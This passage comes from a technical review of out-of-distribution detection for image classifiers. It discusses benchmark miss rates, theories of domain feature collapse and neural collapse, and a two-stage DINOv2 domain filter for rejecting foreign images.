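ICONIC-444 gives the clearest test of whether detection gets easier as images get more foreign. Krumpl and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of the known food. These are the resulting miss rates:

| Detector | Other foods | Non-food items | Photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KNN | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 |
| ReAct | 60.5 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
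| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 |

For KNN and Mahalanobis distance, the order is what a person would expect. ReAct and energy missed more photographs than pieces of glass and stone, although the photographs lack the blue background. Energy's AUROC was lower for photographs (69.3%) than for other foods (77.6%). These results agree with Yang and colleagues' complaint that detectors can miss obviously foreign images, and they come from networks that had never been trained on ImageNet.

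Results vary widely around these averages. Mahalanobis distance's average of 20.4% has a standard deviation of 31.6 points across tasks, networks and training runs, and the method generally worked better with the ResNet than with the transformer. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a food company can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product. When they set the threshold to accept 99% of known food, KNN missed 39.0% of the photographs and Mahalanobis distance missed 35.5%.

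MIDOG shows the same pattern on stained cells. With thresholds set to catch 95% of each OOD set, KNN wrongly flagged an average of 34.9% of the known cells for the more distant sets and 87.5% for the other tumours. Gutbrod and colleagues' MIDOG figures must be false-alarm rates, as on Domain Bench, because they rise in steps of 1/251 and the test has 251 ID images. However, they describe FPR@95 as if they had set the threshold on ID images.

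Two of the other tumour types came from the same institute and scanner as the known one, with the same staining procedure, so they are the closest match to Domain Bench's withheld classes. KNN had AUROCs of 63.3% on the first and 50.6% on the second. Mahalanobis distance had 63.7% and 52.5%, so both detectors were close to guessing on the second type.

The brain scans may not contradict this, even though KNN separated strokes and tumours from the known scans with AUROCs of 96.3% and 96.7%. The stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, so a difference in scanners may explain the result as well as the disease does. KNN also had an AUROC of 97.6% on scans that showed the known conditions but came from a different scanner. If a hospital bought that scanner, the detector could reject most of its patients' scans, whatever their diagnosis.

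Abdi, Caetano and colleagues avoided this confusion in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) by withholding classes from the same dataset. They used six medical datasets, including the colon and kidney sets from Domain Bench, and took the foreign images for each from the other five. They didn't test KNN, Mahalanobis distance or ReAct. Their own detector uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds noise to an image in five steps and records the direction and change of the network's noise estimates. It flags the image if these don't resemble the values for known images.

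Abdi and colleagues' detector averaged an AUROC of 83.3% on withheld classes and 93.7% on foreign images. It scored 92.1% and 96.6% on colon tissue, and 64.6% and 99.9% on kidney tissue. The kidney result matches Domain Bench, where detectors also did very badly on withheld kidney tissue. The colon result shows that unknown tissue isn't always hard to detect. However, the two benchmarks' scores aren't directly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues tended to withhold the rarer classes instead of drawing them at random.

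On average, all but one of the methods in their comparison did worse on withheld classes than on foreign images. The exception was GLOW, which estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. Its AUROC was 56.3% on withheld classes and 35.4% on foreign images, so it usually rated foreign images as more probable than known ones. Because GLOW does not learn to classify, this result shows that a detector can score foreign images as familiar without a classifier having discarded information about the domain.

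On a set of Covid-19 chest X-rays, four of the six methods tested reversed the usual order and detected the withheld class better than foreign images. Abdi and colleagues' own detector had an AUROC of 89.3% on the withheld class and 70.7% on foreign images. Another method, Typ-score, had 93.7% and 57.3%. One of the five foreign sets also consisted of chest X-rays, which may have lowered the foreign-image averages. That can't fully explain Typ-score's result, because an AUROC of zero on that set and 100% on the other four would still average 80%.

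For satellite images, the evidence from other groups is too thin to settle the question, because Smeu and colleagues' test included no foreign images.

### Why the surgical videos reverse the pattern

KNN, Mahalanobis distance and ReAct all did worse on the more distant images than on the nearer ones when tested on PhaKIR. Their AUROCs were 31.2%, 40.2% and 16.6% respectively for bowel polyps, and a little better for eye operations, at 44.3%, 62.8% and 35.2%. ReAct's AUROC for polyps means that it rated the polyp image as more familiar in about five of every six pairings with a frame from a gallbladder operation.

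The polyp test is partly unfair. The classifier names the surgical instrument in a frame, and one of its classes is "no instrument". Of the 1,000 polyp images in the original collection, 990 contain no instrument, so "no instrument" is the right answer for nearly all of them. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the classifier gave this answer with higher scores on the polyp images than on gallbladder frames. By the label-based definition, polyp images without instruments aren't OOD.

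They are also a counterexample to Yang and colleagues' assumption that any image from another domain has an unknown class, because a class for empty or irrelevant pictures can apply in every domain. The colon classifier has such a class, "background", so a nearly blank image from another source could also belong to a known class.

The choice of test video may have made the reversal worse. Gutbrod and colleagues trained the classifier on four operations and took all 427 ID test frames from one other operation. If that patient's anatomy or the lighting was unusual, these frames would lie far from the training features. Averaging over several test operations would show how much of the reversal depends on this operation.

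The choice of feature-based detector can also matter. On images of robotic instruments in pig operations, KNN had an AUROC of 40.9% and Mahalanobis distance had 94.8%, although both used the same feature vectors. The classifier tended to label these instruments "grasper", with an average probability of 94.0%, compared with 79.1% when it gave that label to known images. KNN failed because the robotic instruments' features lay close to those of real graspers.

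Mahalanobis distance probably succeeded because it gives more weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. Residual, a detector that measures only the part of a feature vector in those directions, did equally well, with an AUROC of 95.5%. The final features therefore contained the information needed to reject the robotic instruments, but KNN gave it too little weight.

### What earlier layers can detect

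The best detectors on both large benchmarks used several layers of the network. On OpenMIBOOD, the original multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 100%, 98.5% and 100% on the more distant sets of MIDOG, PhaKIR and OASIS-3. On ICONIC-444, GRAM missed 0.00% of the photographs, while KNN missed 18.9%. GRAM records how features vary together at each layer and flags images that depart from the patterns in the training data.

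Early layers respond to simple properties such as colours and edges, which often differ between domains, so a detector can reject a photograph for lacking a blue background without learning much about food. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that comparing the brightness of images could work about as well as using a network's deeper layers.

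The drawback is that a detector may reject known classes because of a harmless change in appearance. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.2% on MIDOG cells from other scanners, even though the tumour type and the three classes were the same. KNN and ordinary Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 58.0% and 58.6%, so they would accept most of these cells. Gutbrod and colleagues regard detecting a new scanner as useful, because a medical classifier may not work properly on its images. But if a laboratory has checked that its classifier works on the new scanner, these detections would all be false alarms.

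The multi-layer detector was also much weaker when the scanner stayed the same. Its AUROC was 71.5% and 73.8% on the two tumour types from the original scanner and at least 98.9% on all the others. Its overall lead therefore comes mostly from detecting changes of equipment or staining. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, it also learned its layer weights from the OOD datasets used in the test, which gave it an unfair advantage. In later work on multi-layer features, Krumpl and colleagues found that this weighting favoured early layers on MIDOG, middle layers on PhaKIR and late layers on ImageNet. A developer without suitable OOD examples would have trouble choosing the right layers in advance.

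GRAM needed no such weights, but it was unreliable on objects from the sorting machine. In the almond task, it missed 93.4% of rye flakes, which look somewhat like pieces of almond. It also missed 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. These objects were photographed with the same camera, lighting and background as the almonds, so a check for photographs from other sources would not keep them out of the food.

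### Whether broader training helps

Pretraining on ImageNet improved detection when Krumpl and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on the almond task both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. It lowered KNN's miss rate from 34.1% to 19.5% on photographs and from 61.8% to 47.1% on other foods. The gain on photographs may be inflated because some of them came from ImageNet's own test set, but this overlap can't explain the gain on other foods.

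Pretraining didn't guarantee good results, however. With ViT-B/16, a larger pretrained network, KNN missed 51.6% of photographs and 49.4% of other foods, while ViM missed 0.00% of the photographs. As with the robotic instruments, the features contained information that KNN didn't use well.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, did much worse. Krumpl and colleagues used it without further training and scored each image by how well it matched written descriptions of the almond classes. Even after they adjusted the descriptions, CLIP classified only 34.7% of the known images correctly. One detector based on CLIP missed 99.0% of the photographs and had an AUROC of 22.9%, so it usually rated an ordinary photograph as more familiar than an almond on the sorting machine.

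They conclude that CLIP and similar models can't be a universal solution for OOD detection. Their results are good evidence against matching specialised images with text, but provide little evidence about a frozen DINOv2 with KNN, which doesn't use class names such as "almond".

Abdi and colleagues found a related weakness in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC on withheld blood-cell classes was 59.7%, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on colon tissue. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, the ImageNet model scored 45.6%, while a model trained on kidney tissue scored 86.8%. These tests cover only withheld classes, where frozen DINOv2 was also weak, so they do not show how well the ImageNet model would detect foreign images.

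## Why a classifier trained on one domain misses foreign images

The Domain Bench group has published two explanations. In 2025 it argued that a classifier trained on one domain loses the information that identifies the domain. In 2026 it argued that training squeezes the feature vectors into a few directions, which leaves little room to represent differences between domains. Both ideas are plausible, but neither proof shows that a trained classifier must miss foreign images, and the degree of squeezing does not predict which datasets have the worst detection.

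### Domain feature collapse

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written $H$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among six equally common tissue types has about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(x;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid x)$$

It is zero when the two are independent.

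Yang and colleagues divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, and assume that these are independent. For a colon patch, $x_y$ might be the arrangement of the cells and $x_d$ the colours of the stain. They call a feature vector $z$ sufficient if the image has nothing to add about the class $y$ once $z$ is known, or $I(x;y \mid z)=0$. A complete copy of the image would be sufficient, so they also need a reason for the network to discard things. They get it from the information bottleneck loss:

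$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalises everything that $z$ retains about the image, the second rewards information about the class, and $\beta$ sets the balance. They prove that on a single-domain dataset, every sufficient $z$ that minimises this loss has $I(x_d;z)=0$, which they call domain feature collapse. For example, they suggest that a model might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore his colour.

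The proof compares feature vectors that depend on $x_y$, on $x_d$ or on both. A slightly shorter version goes as follows:

1. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without any randomness, so $I(x;z)=H(z)$.
2. Every sufficient $z$ contains all the information that the image has about the class, so $I(z;y)$ is the same for all of them. The best one is therefore the one with the lowest entropy.
3. That entropy has two parts, $H(z) = I(x_y;z) + H(z \mid x_y)$. The first part is at least $H(y)$. The second is above zero whenever $z$ changes with the domain features while the class features stay the same.
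4. The class label itself is a sufficient $z$ with entropy $H(y)$. Any $z$ that also varies with $x_d$ has a higher entropy and so a higher loss.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which rewards correct predictions and has no term for $I(x;z)$. Yang and colleagues assume that training compresses the features anyway, but acknowledge that a large network with little regularisation may not compress them fully.

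Under the full compression in step 4, the optimal $z$ contains only the class, so the colon classifier could produce only six different feature vectors for its training images. Real classifiers clearly don't compress this much. KNN averaged 91.1% AUROC on foreign images with the fine-tuned ResNet-50, which would be impossible if every foreign image mapped exactly to one of a few known vectors.

### Information on training images and on foreign images

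The biggest gap in the argument is that the theorem measures $I(x_d;z)$ over the training images. These all have the same domain label, so no feature vector can contain information about it. That is also true of a frozen DINOv2, which still separates colon slides from foreign images almost perfectly.

The domain features can still vary a little within the domain, for example between lighter and darker purple. The theorem implies that a fully compressed $z$ contains no information about this variation, but the theorem doesn't determine how the network will respond to a colour outside the training range.

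A simple function shows the difference. Suppose that $x_d$ is a single number between 0 and 1 for every training image, and that $c(x_y)$ is the correct class. Let the feature vector be

$$z = \big(c(x_y),\; \max(0,\, x_d - 1)\big)$$

On the training images the second entry is always 0, so $z$ is sufficient, has the lowest possible entropy and contains no information about $x_d$. It meets every condition of the theorem. But a foreign image with $x_d=5$ gets a second entry of 4, which no training image has, so any distance-based detector could catch it.

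Functions like this are common in neural networks. ResNet-50 replaces negative values with zero after most of its steps, so a unit can stay at zero for all colon tissue and still respond strongly to an image of a digit. A network that starts from ImageNet weights probably has many such units. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, could gradually remove them, and so could changes in earlier layers. Whether this happens depends on the details of training, which the theorem does not cover.

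To cover partial collapse, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to the lowest possible error rate. Suppose that half of the images are foreign, and let $d$ record which ones. The inequality then reduces to

$$H_b(e) \geq 1 - I(d;z)$$

where $e$ is the detector's error rate and $H_b(e)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. If $z$ contains 0.1 bits about whether an image is foreign, every detector must make at least 32% errors. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%.

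The inequality implies that good detection requires this information, but a detector may have the information and use it badly, so poor detection doesn't prove that it is missing. Yang and colleagues concede in their discussion that their experiments do not show $I(x_d;z)$ to be zero, but elsewhere in the paper they write that poor performance implies low information. Fano's inequality also applies here to a mixture of known and foreign images, so its $I(d;z)$ is a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

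Their own colon results show how much information a poor score can miss. With its threshold set to catch 95% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, MSP on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 wrongly flagged 72.4% of colon patches. In an equal mixture, the error rate is 38.7%, which guarantees only 0.04 bits of information about which dataset an image came from. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same feature vectors, wrongly flagged 3.1%, for an error rate of about 4%, which guarantees 0.76 bits. The same calculation guarantees 0.83 bits for the frozen DINOv2, so fine-tuning can't have destroyed much of the information on this pair of datasets. On Food, even Mahalanobis distance did badly, so the information could be missing there.

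### The geometric account

The 2026 explanation requires only that the information end up in directions where the features hardly vary, not that it vanish. Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

The idea that a network can map unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones predates both papers. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues called it feature collapse in 2021, in work on estimating a network's uncertainty. Yang and colleagues build mainly on a related finding, neural collapse, which they credit to Papyan and colleagues. In neural collapse, when a deep classifier trains for long enough, the feature vectors of each class move towards a single point, and the points for the different classes end up equally far apart. With $C$ classes, these points span at most $C-1$ directions.

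To measure how far this has gone, Yang and colleagues split the covariance matrix of the features into variation between the class means and variation around them:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

They report the share of the total variance that lies within classes, which full neural collapse would reduce to zero. They also compute the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the features vary in:

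$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

Here $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$. Variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, the effective rank is 1.4.

The table shows the results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, along with KNN's FPR@95 on foreign images.

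| Dataset | Training images | Known classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Test accuracy | KNN, foreign images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colon | 46,650 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 99.7% | 13.3 |
| Fashion | 31,500 | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 98.4% | 14.9 |
| Food | 50,250 | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.9% | 62.8 |
| Tissue | 108,060 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 78.9% | 31.5 |
| Yoga | 2,307 | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 84.8% | 33.9 |
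| EuroSAT | 14,625 | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 99.3% | 31.4 |
| Garbage | 2,310 | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 90.0% | 31.8 |
| Rock | 1,245 | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 66.5% | 60.4 |

The colon classifier uses about five of its 2,048 directions, almost exactly the number neural collapse predicts for six classes. A typical patch is about 0.08 from the mean of its class, while the class means are about 1.4 apart. Yang and colleagues classify six of the datasets as severely collapsed because their effective rank is close to the number of classes. They classify Garbage and Rock as mildly collapsed.

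The measured ranks are low, but this may have little to do with training on a single domain. The features of a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached full neural collapse would vary in at most nine directions, even though its training photographs are varied. Yang and colleagues respond that in a multi-domain dataset, the directions that separate the classes also reflect differences between domains. This is reasonable, since separating airplanes from dogs partly means separating sky from grass. But they measured only single-domain datasets, so they can't show that a multi-domain classifier with equally low rank detects foreign images better.

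### Why training might suppress the domain

The proposed mechanism is that cross-entropy gives the network no reason to preserve features that are the same for every class, while weight decay and similar pressures discourage it from spending capacity on them. Random changes to the training images, such as altered colours, also teach the network to ignore style. Yang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear model that has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$:

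$$x = y\,a + s, \qquad z = Ax$$

The vector $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. They argue that training with a penalty on large weights produces a matrix $A$ that responds only to $a$. If an image then shifts by some $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, its feature vector stays the same, because $A\delta=0$.

This explains why the model would miss a known image with an unfamiliar tint. A handwritten digit has its own value along $a$, rather than that of a colon patch with a harmless shift added. If it contains no evidence for either class, that value will be near zero, halfway between the two classes, where both KNN and MSP should flag it. For the detector to miss a foreign image, there must be collapse and the image must also happen to resemble a known class in the directions that remain.

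Training also doesn't necessarily discard everything at right angles to $a$. Suppose one measurement of a slide depends on both cell density and stain strength, and another depends only on stain strength. The second has no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives a cleaner measure of cell density. Using the second measurement would therefore help a classifier, even though it is purely a domain feature.

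### What the distance bound proves

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how well KNN can work after collapse. They separate each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, which contains the few directions with most of the variance, and a part outside it. The bound is

$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \leq L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2$$

The left side is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the ID scores must move to match the distribution of the OOD scores. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between ID and OOD features inside the class subspace, $\tau^2$ limits the average squared length of the part of the features outside it, and $L_k$ is at most 1.

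A small $\varepsilon$ means that foreign images look like known classes inside the class subspace. Yang and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small rather than deriving it from single-domain training, although this is most of what needs explaining.

Detection can be perfect even if both terms are small, because it depends on the order of the scores and the bound limits only the size of the gap between them. Suppose every known image coincides with a training image, so its KNN score is 0. Suppose also that every foreign image matches a training image inside the class subspace but lies 0.1 away from it outside that subspace, so its score is 0.1. The two distributions are only 0.1 apart, but any threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates them completely, and the AUROC is 100%.

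The same example shows an error in the theorem. Here $\varepsilon=0$ and $\tau=0.1$, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.04, but the actual gap is 0.1. The first step of the published proof gives a term proportional to $\tau$, which would be large enough to cover this gap. The proof later replaces $\tau$ with $\tau^2$ using a lemma about squared distances, but KNN uses ordinary distances. Correcting this would keep the general idea but weaken the bound most when $\tau$ is small, which is the case that matters for collapsed features.

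Mahalanobis distance should be able to detect a small gap, because it divides by the variance in each direction. Yang and colleagues reply that practical versions add a constant $\lambda$ to the variances, which limits the contribution from outside the class subspace to the order of $\tau^2/\lambda$. But this also limits only the size of the scores, not their ranking.

The argument is stronger for detectors that use logits. After neural collapse, the final layer responds almost entirely to directions inside the class subspace, so differences outside that subspace have little effect on the logits. This fits the benchmark results, where MSP and energy did much worse than Mahalanobis distance on foreign images.

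Yang and colleagues also measured how far feature vectors extend outside the class subspace. In 38 of the 40 runs with ordinary training, foreign images extended further on average than known ones. They say their theory predicted this, but the result fits poorly with their claim that training suppresses these directions for both known and foreign images. The averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, but they suggest that many foreign images differ from known ones in directions that have little effect on the logits and that KNN underweights, as it seems to have done with the robotic instruments in the surgical benchmark.

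### Collapse does not predict the worst datasets

The least collapsed classifiers are not consistently the best at detecting foreign images, though they should be if collapse caused the errors. Yang and colleagues write that standard detectors should succeed when features spread over many directions. But Rock has by far the highest effective rank, 308, and KNN's score of 60.4% on foreign images there is worse than on any other dataset except Food. Tissue is severely collapsed, yet Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of only 3.7% there.

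Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between effective rank per class and KNN's FPR@95 is 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order and −1 the reverse. The theory predicts a negative correlation. Eight datasets are too few to establish a positive relationship, but they don't support the predicted negative one.

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences in collapse to how varied the images within each class are, but the amount of training explains them about as well. Rock, Yoga and Garbage have the smallest training sets and the three largest shares of variance within classes. Every ResNet-50 trained for 300 passes through its data in batches of 256 images, so the Rock classifier received about 1,500 updates and the colon classifier about 55,000. Neural collapse develops late in training, so the Rock classifier may have stopped training too early to reach it. Training the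 colon classifier on only 1,245 patches would help to separate the two explanations.

Comparisons within one dataset support the theory more. Yang and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned a network that started with rich features, its effective rank fell during training and its FPR@95 tended to rise. Their teacher-guided training, which raises the effective rank on most datasets, also improved average detection. Fine-tuning and teacher-guided training both affect more than the rank, so these results don't show that rank itself is the cause, but they are better evidence than the comparison between datasets.

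### Weak classifiers and low resolution

Classification accuracy predicts KNN's results on foreign images much better than effective rank does. The rank correlation between accuracy and FPR@95 is −0.90, so KNN nearly always did worse where the classifier was less accurate. The correlation for Mahalanobis distance is weaker, at −0.57, mainly because Tissue has mediocre accuracy but excellent detection.

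A weak classifier could raise FPR@95, which measures false alarms on known images, by placing many of those images far from its training clusters. Only 2.0% of the Food classifier's feature variance was within classes, but it misclassified 47% of its test images. If those images had landed near the means of the wrong classes, the within-class share would be about 70%, so the 2.0% must describe the training images, which the network had largely memorised. Many test images of known dishes probably land outside these tight clusters, so the detector flags them as unfamiliar. Food and Rock could have high false-alarm rates for this reason even if their classifiers had retained plenty of information about the domain.

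The Food classifier probably trained on images 64 pixels wide, and this low resolution may have made it worse at detecting foreign images. Resolution can't be the only cause, because KNN still had an FPR@95 of 48.4% on foreign images with a DINOv2 model fine-tuned on Food at 224 pixels.

An older experiment by the same group provides further evidence against low resolution as the explanation. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on food photographs 64 pixels wide using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that alters each picture in two ways and trains the network to give both versions similar features. With KNN, the network had an FPR@95 of 0.0% and an AUROC of 99.8% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10. Networks trained the same way on faces and cars had FPR@95 values of 0.1% and 8.1%, respectively.

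Like SimCLR, the supervised contrastive ResNet-50 on Domain Bench was trained from scratch with a contrastive method, for 500 epochs, but it used the class labels. On Food, KNN averaged 44.0% over the eight foreign sets. The comparison isn't exact, because SimCLR's score covers only CIFAR-10, whose small pictures may be easier to detect because they are blurry. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the failure comes from training on class labels rather than from training on a narrow set of images.

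The SimCLR results are also evidence against the idea that good detection comes from stored information about the domain. SimCLR training rewards a model no more than supervised training does for recording that all its pictures show food. But it does require the model to tell thousands of individual pictures apart, which takes many kinds of features, and some of these presumably respond unusually to a photograph of a truck. This supports the geometric account's general idea that a varied feature space helps detection, even though effective rank is a poor measure of how much it helps.

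### Explanations that do not depend on the domain

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more general criticism that applies to every detector built on a supervised classifier. They argue that logit-based detectors use uncertainty and feature-based detectors use distance in feature space, neither of which is the same as being OOD. An ambiguous picture of a known class can produce high uncertainty, and an unknown class can have features close to those of known classes. They conclude that some errors are unavoidable, and that larger models, more data, combining features with logits, and training on example outliers don't remove the problem.

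This criticism fits the finding that several detectors had similar AUROCs on foreign images whether the classifier had trained on Domain Bench or on CIFAR-10. If supervised features are generally unsuited to the task, the failure of single-domain classifiers needs no separate explanation. But the criticism doesn't explain why fine-tuning DINOv2 made KNN so much worse at detecting foreign images. KNN used distance in feature space both before and after fine-tuning, so the features must account for the difference. Fine-tuning on varied photographs might cause similar damage. The group's 2026 paper cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which fine-tuning a whole network distorted its pretrained features and reduced accuracy under distribution shift by up to 7% compared with training only a final layer.

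Whether a foreign image is detected may also depend on what the classifier has learned to look at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied artefacts, such as coloured marks, in images that otherwise belong to the training distribution. They labelled the colour of the artefacts in 11,355 images from three public datasets and made copies with the colours swapped. Among artefacts that are hard to detect, those that resembled the part of the image the classifier relies on, for example in colour, were usually easier to detect than those that didn't.

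This makes sense if the network responds mainly to things that look relevant to its classes, though most people would expect the opposite. A similar effect could explain why the colon classifier's detectors often handled black-and-white digits worse than some more complicated images. Anthony and colleagues tested artefacts rather than whole foreign images, so this is only a possibility.

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) uses "blind spot" to mean sensitivity to irrelevant changes that ordinary training need not remove, which is almost the reverse of missing foreign images. Its main theorem requires the irrelevant feature to help predict the label even when the relevant features are known. Domain features in a single-domain dataset don't help predict the label, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

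### Why features learned without labels miss unknown classes

Frozen DINOv2 has the opposite weakness. It detects nearly all foreign images but does poorly on withheld classes. Yang and colleagues had described this kind of failure, which they called label blindness, before they proposed domain feature collapse.

Their theorem applies to a network trained on a task other than predicting class labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, where the first determines the answer to the training task and the second determines the class. A sufficient feature vector that minimises the information bottleneck loss then contains no information about the second part. A detector that uses only this vector therefore cannot tell a known class from an unknown one.

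This is the same theorem as domain feature collapse, with the same proof and different variable names. In both, training removes whatever is independent of the training task, whether that task is predicting class labels or something else. Both results therefore assume full compression and share the weakness of measuring information over the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues prove that training only on the known classes can't make a network learn what those classes have in common if the class is independent of the training task. Choosing images by one of two independent properties doesn't change the distribution of the other. For example, collecting only happy and angry faces doesn't change how much there is to learn about whose faces they are.

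These are the AUROC figures from the group's tests with withheld facial expressions, cars and dishes:

| Detector | Facial expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR with KNN | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation prediction with KNN | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

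The diffusion model fills in hidden parts of an image and scores how much the result differs from the original. CLIPN is a detector that matches images with text. The table shows one of several scoring rules for each.

Most of the methods without labels performed close to chance. The same SimCLR networks detected CIFAR-10 pictures extremely well, so the problem was specific to unknown classes. Yang and colleagues also made heatmaps of the regions that a SimCLR network used on faces and found little response around the mouth and eyebrows, where most of the evidence about an expression is.

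CLIPN's results show how much the training data matters. It beat the supervised baseline on the car and food datasets, and its training captions often gave a car's make and model or a dish's name. But it did worse than chance on facial expressions, and captions containing "angry" often went with pictures without a face, such as a picture of a fist. CLIPN never trained on the class labels of these datasets, but its captions for cars and food contained much the same information.

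Labels matter less when the classes differ more in general appearance. Telling a ship from a dog, for example, requires features useful for almost any visual task. When Yang and colleagues withheld classes from CIFAR-10, SimCLR with KNN had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for supervised MSP.

Frozen DINOv2 is probably somewhere between these cases. Its average AUROC of 65.1% on withheld classes is poor but well above chance, so its features can't be independent of the classes. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because DINOv2 learned from a huge, varied collection rather than from the known classes of one dataset. A better explanation for the low AUROC may be that KNN weights every direction in DINOv2's feature space equally, so the few directions that separate muscle from mucus have little effect on the distance.

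In 2025, Yang and colleagues argued that no single feature space trained on one domain can be best for detecting both foreign images and unknown classes. Their results show a trade-off on most datasets, though its severity varies. On the Colon dataset, fine-tuning DINOv2 greatly improved KNN's detection of withheld tissue and barely affected its detection of foreign images.

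## How to add a domain filter, what it gains and where it fails

If no single feature space detects both foreign images and unknown classes well, a developer can use two. A domain filter measures how far each image lies from the training images in the feature space of a frozen pretrained model, and rejects those that are too far away. The images that pass go on to an ordinary detector. Yang and colleagues proposed this version in 2025. Looking at the domain separately is an older idea. In *Background Matters*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2023) objected that existing detectors concentrate on what an image shows, such as a vehicle among fruit, and neglect the background features that mark its domain.

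### The two stages

The filter is the KNN detector of Sun and colleagues, applied to a small frozen DINOv2 instead of the classifier. The developer sets it up once:

1. Run every training image through the frozen DINOv2 and store its feature vector, a list of 384 numbers.
2. For each training image, find the distance $d_{50}$ to its 50th nearest stored vector.
3. Set the domain threshold $t_d$ at the 99th percentile of those distances, so that $P(d_{50} \leq t_d) = p = 0.99$.

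Each new image then goes through two checks:

4. Compute its $d_{50}$ in the DINOv2 features. If this is greater than $t_d$, reject the image as foreign and stop.
5. Otherwise, compute an ordinary OOD score, such as KNN, Mahalanobis distance or ReAct, from the fine-tuned classifier's features. Reject the image if this score is above a second threshold $\tau$.

In the colon example, the chest X-ray and the handwritten digit should fail at step 4. The patch of cancer epithelium should pass because it comes from the right domain, and step 5 then has to flag it as an unknown tissue. The procedure assumes that every image of a known class comes from within the domain.

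The two stages use different features because frozen DINOv2 is better at separating domains, while the fine-tuned classifier is better at separating known tissues from unknown ones. Running both checks on the classifier's features would achieve little, since an image of a digit whose features are close to those of mucosa would pass both.

The extra storage is small. The DINOv2 features of 46,650 colon patches take up about 72 megabytes at four bytes per number. Running a second network on every image adds more overhead. The second network is needed even if the classifier is a fine-tuned DINOv2, because fine-tuning has changed its weights.

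### Why averaging the two scores can do worse

Yang and colleagues argue against the simpler design of averaging the two scores, because the worse detector for each task would worsen the better one's results. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and each score is a percentile, meaning the share of known images with a lower score.

| Image | DINOv2 score | Classifier score | Average |
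|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digit | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Withheld cancer epithelium | 50 | 96 | 73 |
| Slightly unusual known patch | 90 | 60 | 75 |

The average score ranks the known patch as more foreign than either OOD image. With the filter, the digit fails the first check because its score is above 99. The other two images pass, and the second stage ranks them correctly, with scores of 96 and 60.

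The argument is reasonable, but Yang and colleagues did not report a test of averaging. Averaging could work or fail depending on how the scores are scaled. If the digit were 20 standard deviations from the training images in DINOv2's features, an average of standardised scores would still catch it. Taking the larger of the two percentiles would also give the right order here. The example therefore counts against a plain average of percentiles, but other ways of combining the two scores could still work.

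### What the filter gains

These are the average FPR@95 figures for foreign images on the ten datasets other than Rock, before and after Yang and colleagues added the filter:

| Second-stage detector | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Contrastive ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KNN | 25.8 → 2.5 | 25.4 → 3.2 | 32.9 → 3.2 |
| ReAct | 47.7 → 4.1 | 36.4 → 3.7 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 16.2 → 11.8 | 18.5 → 2.9 | 34.7 → 11.6 |

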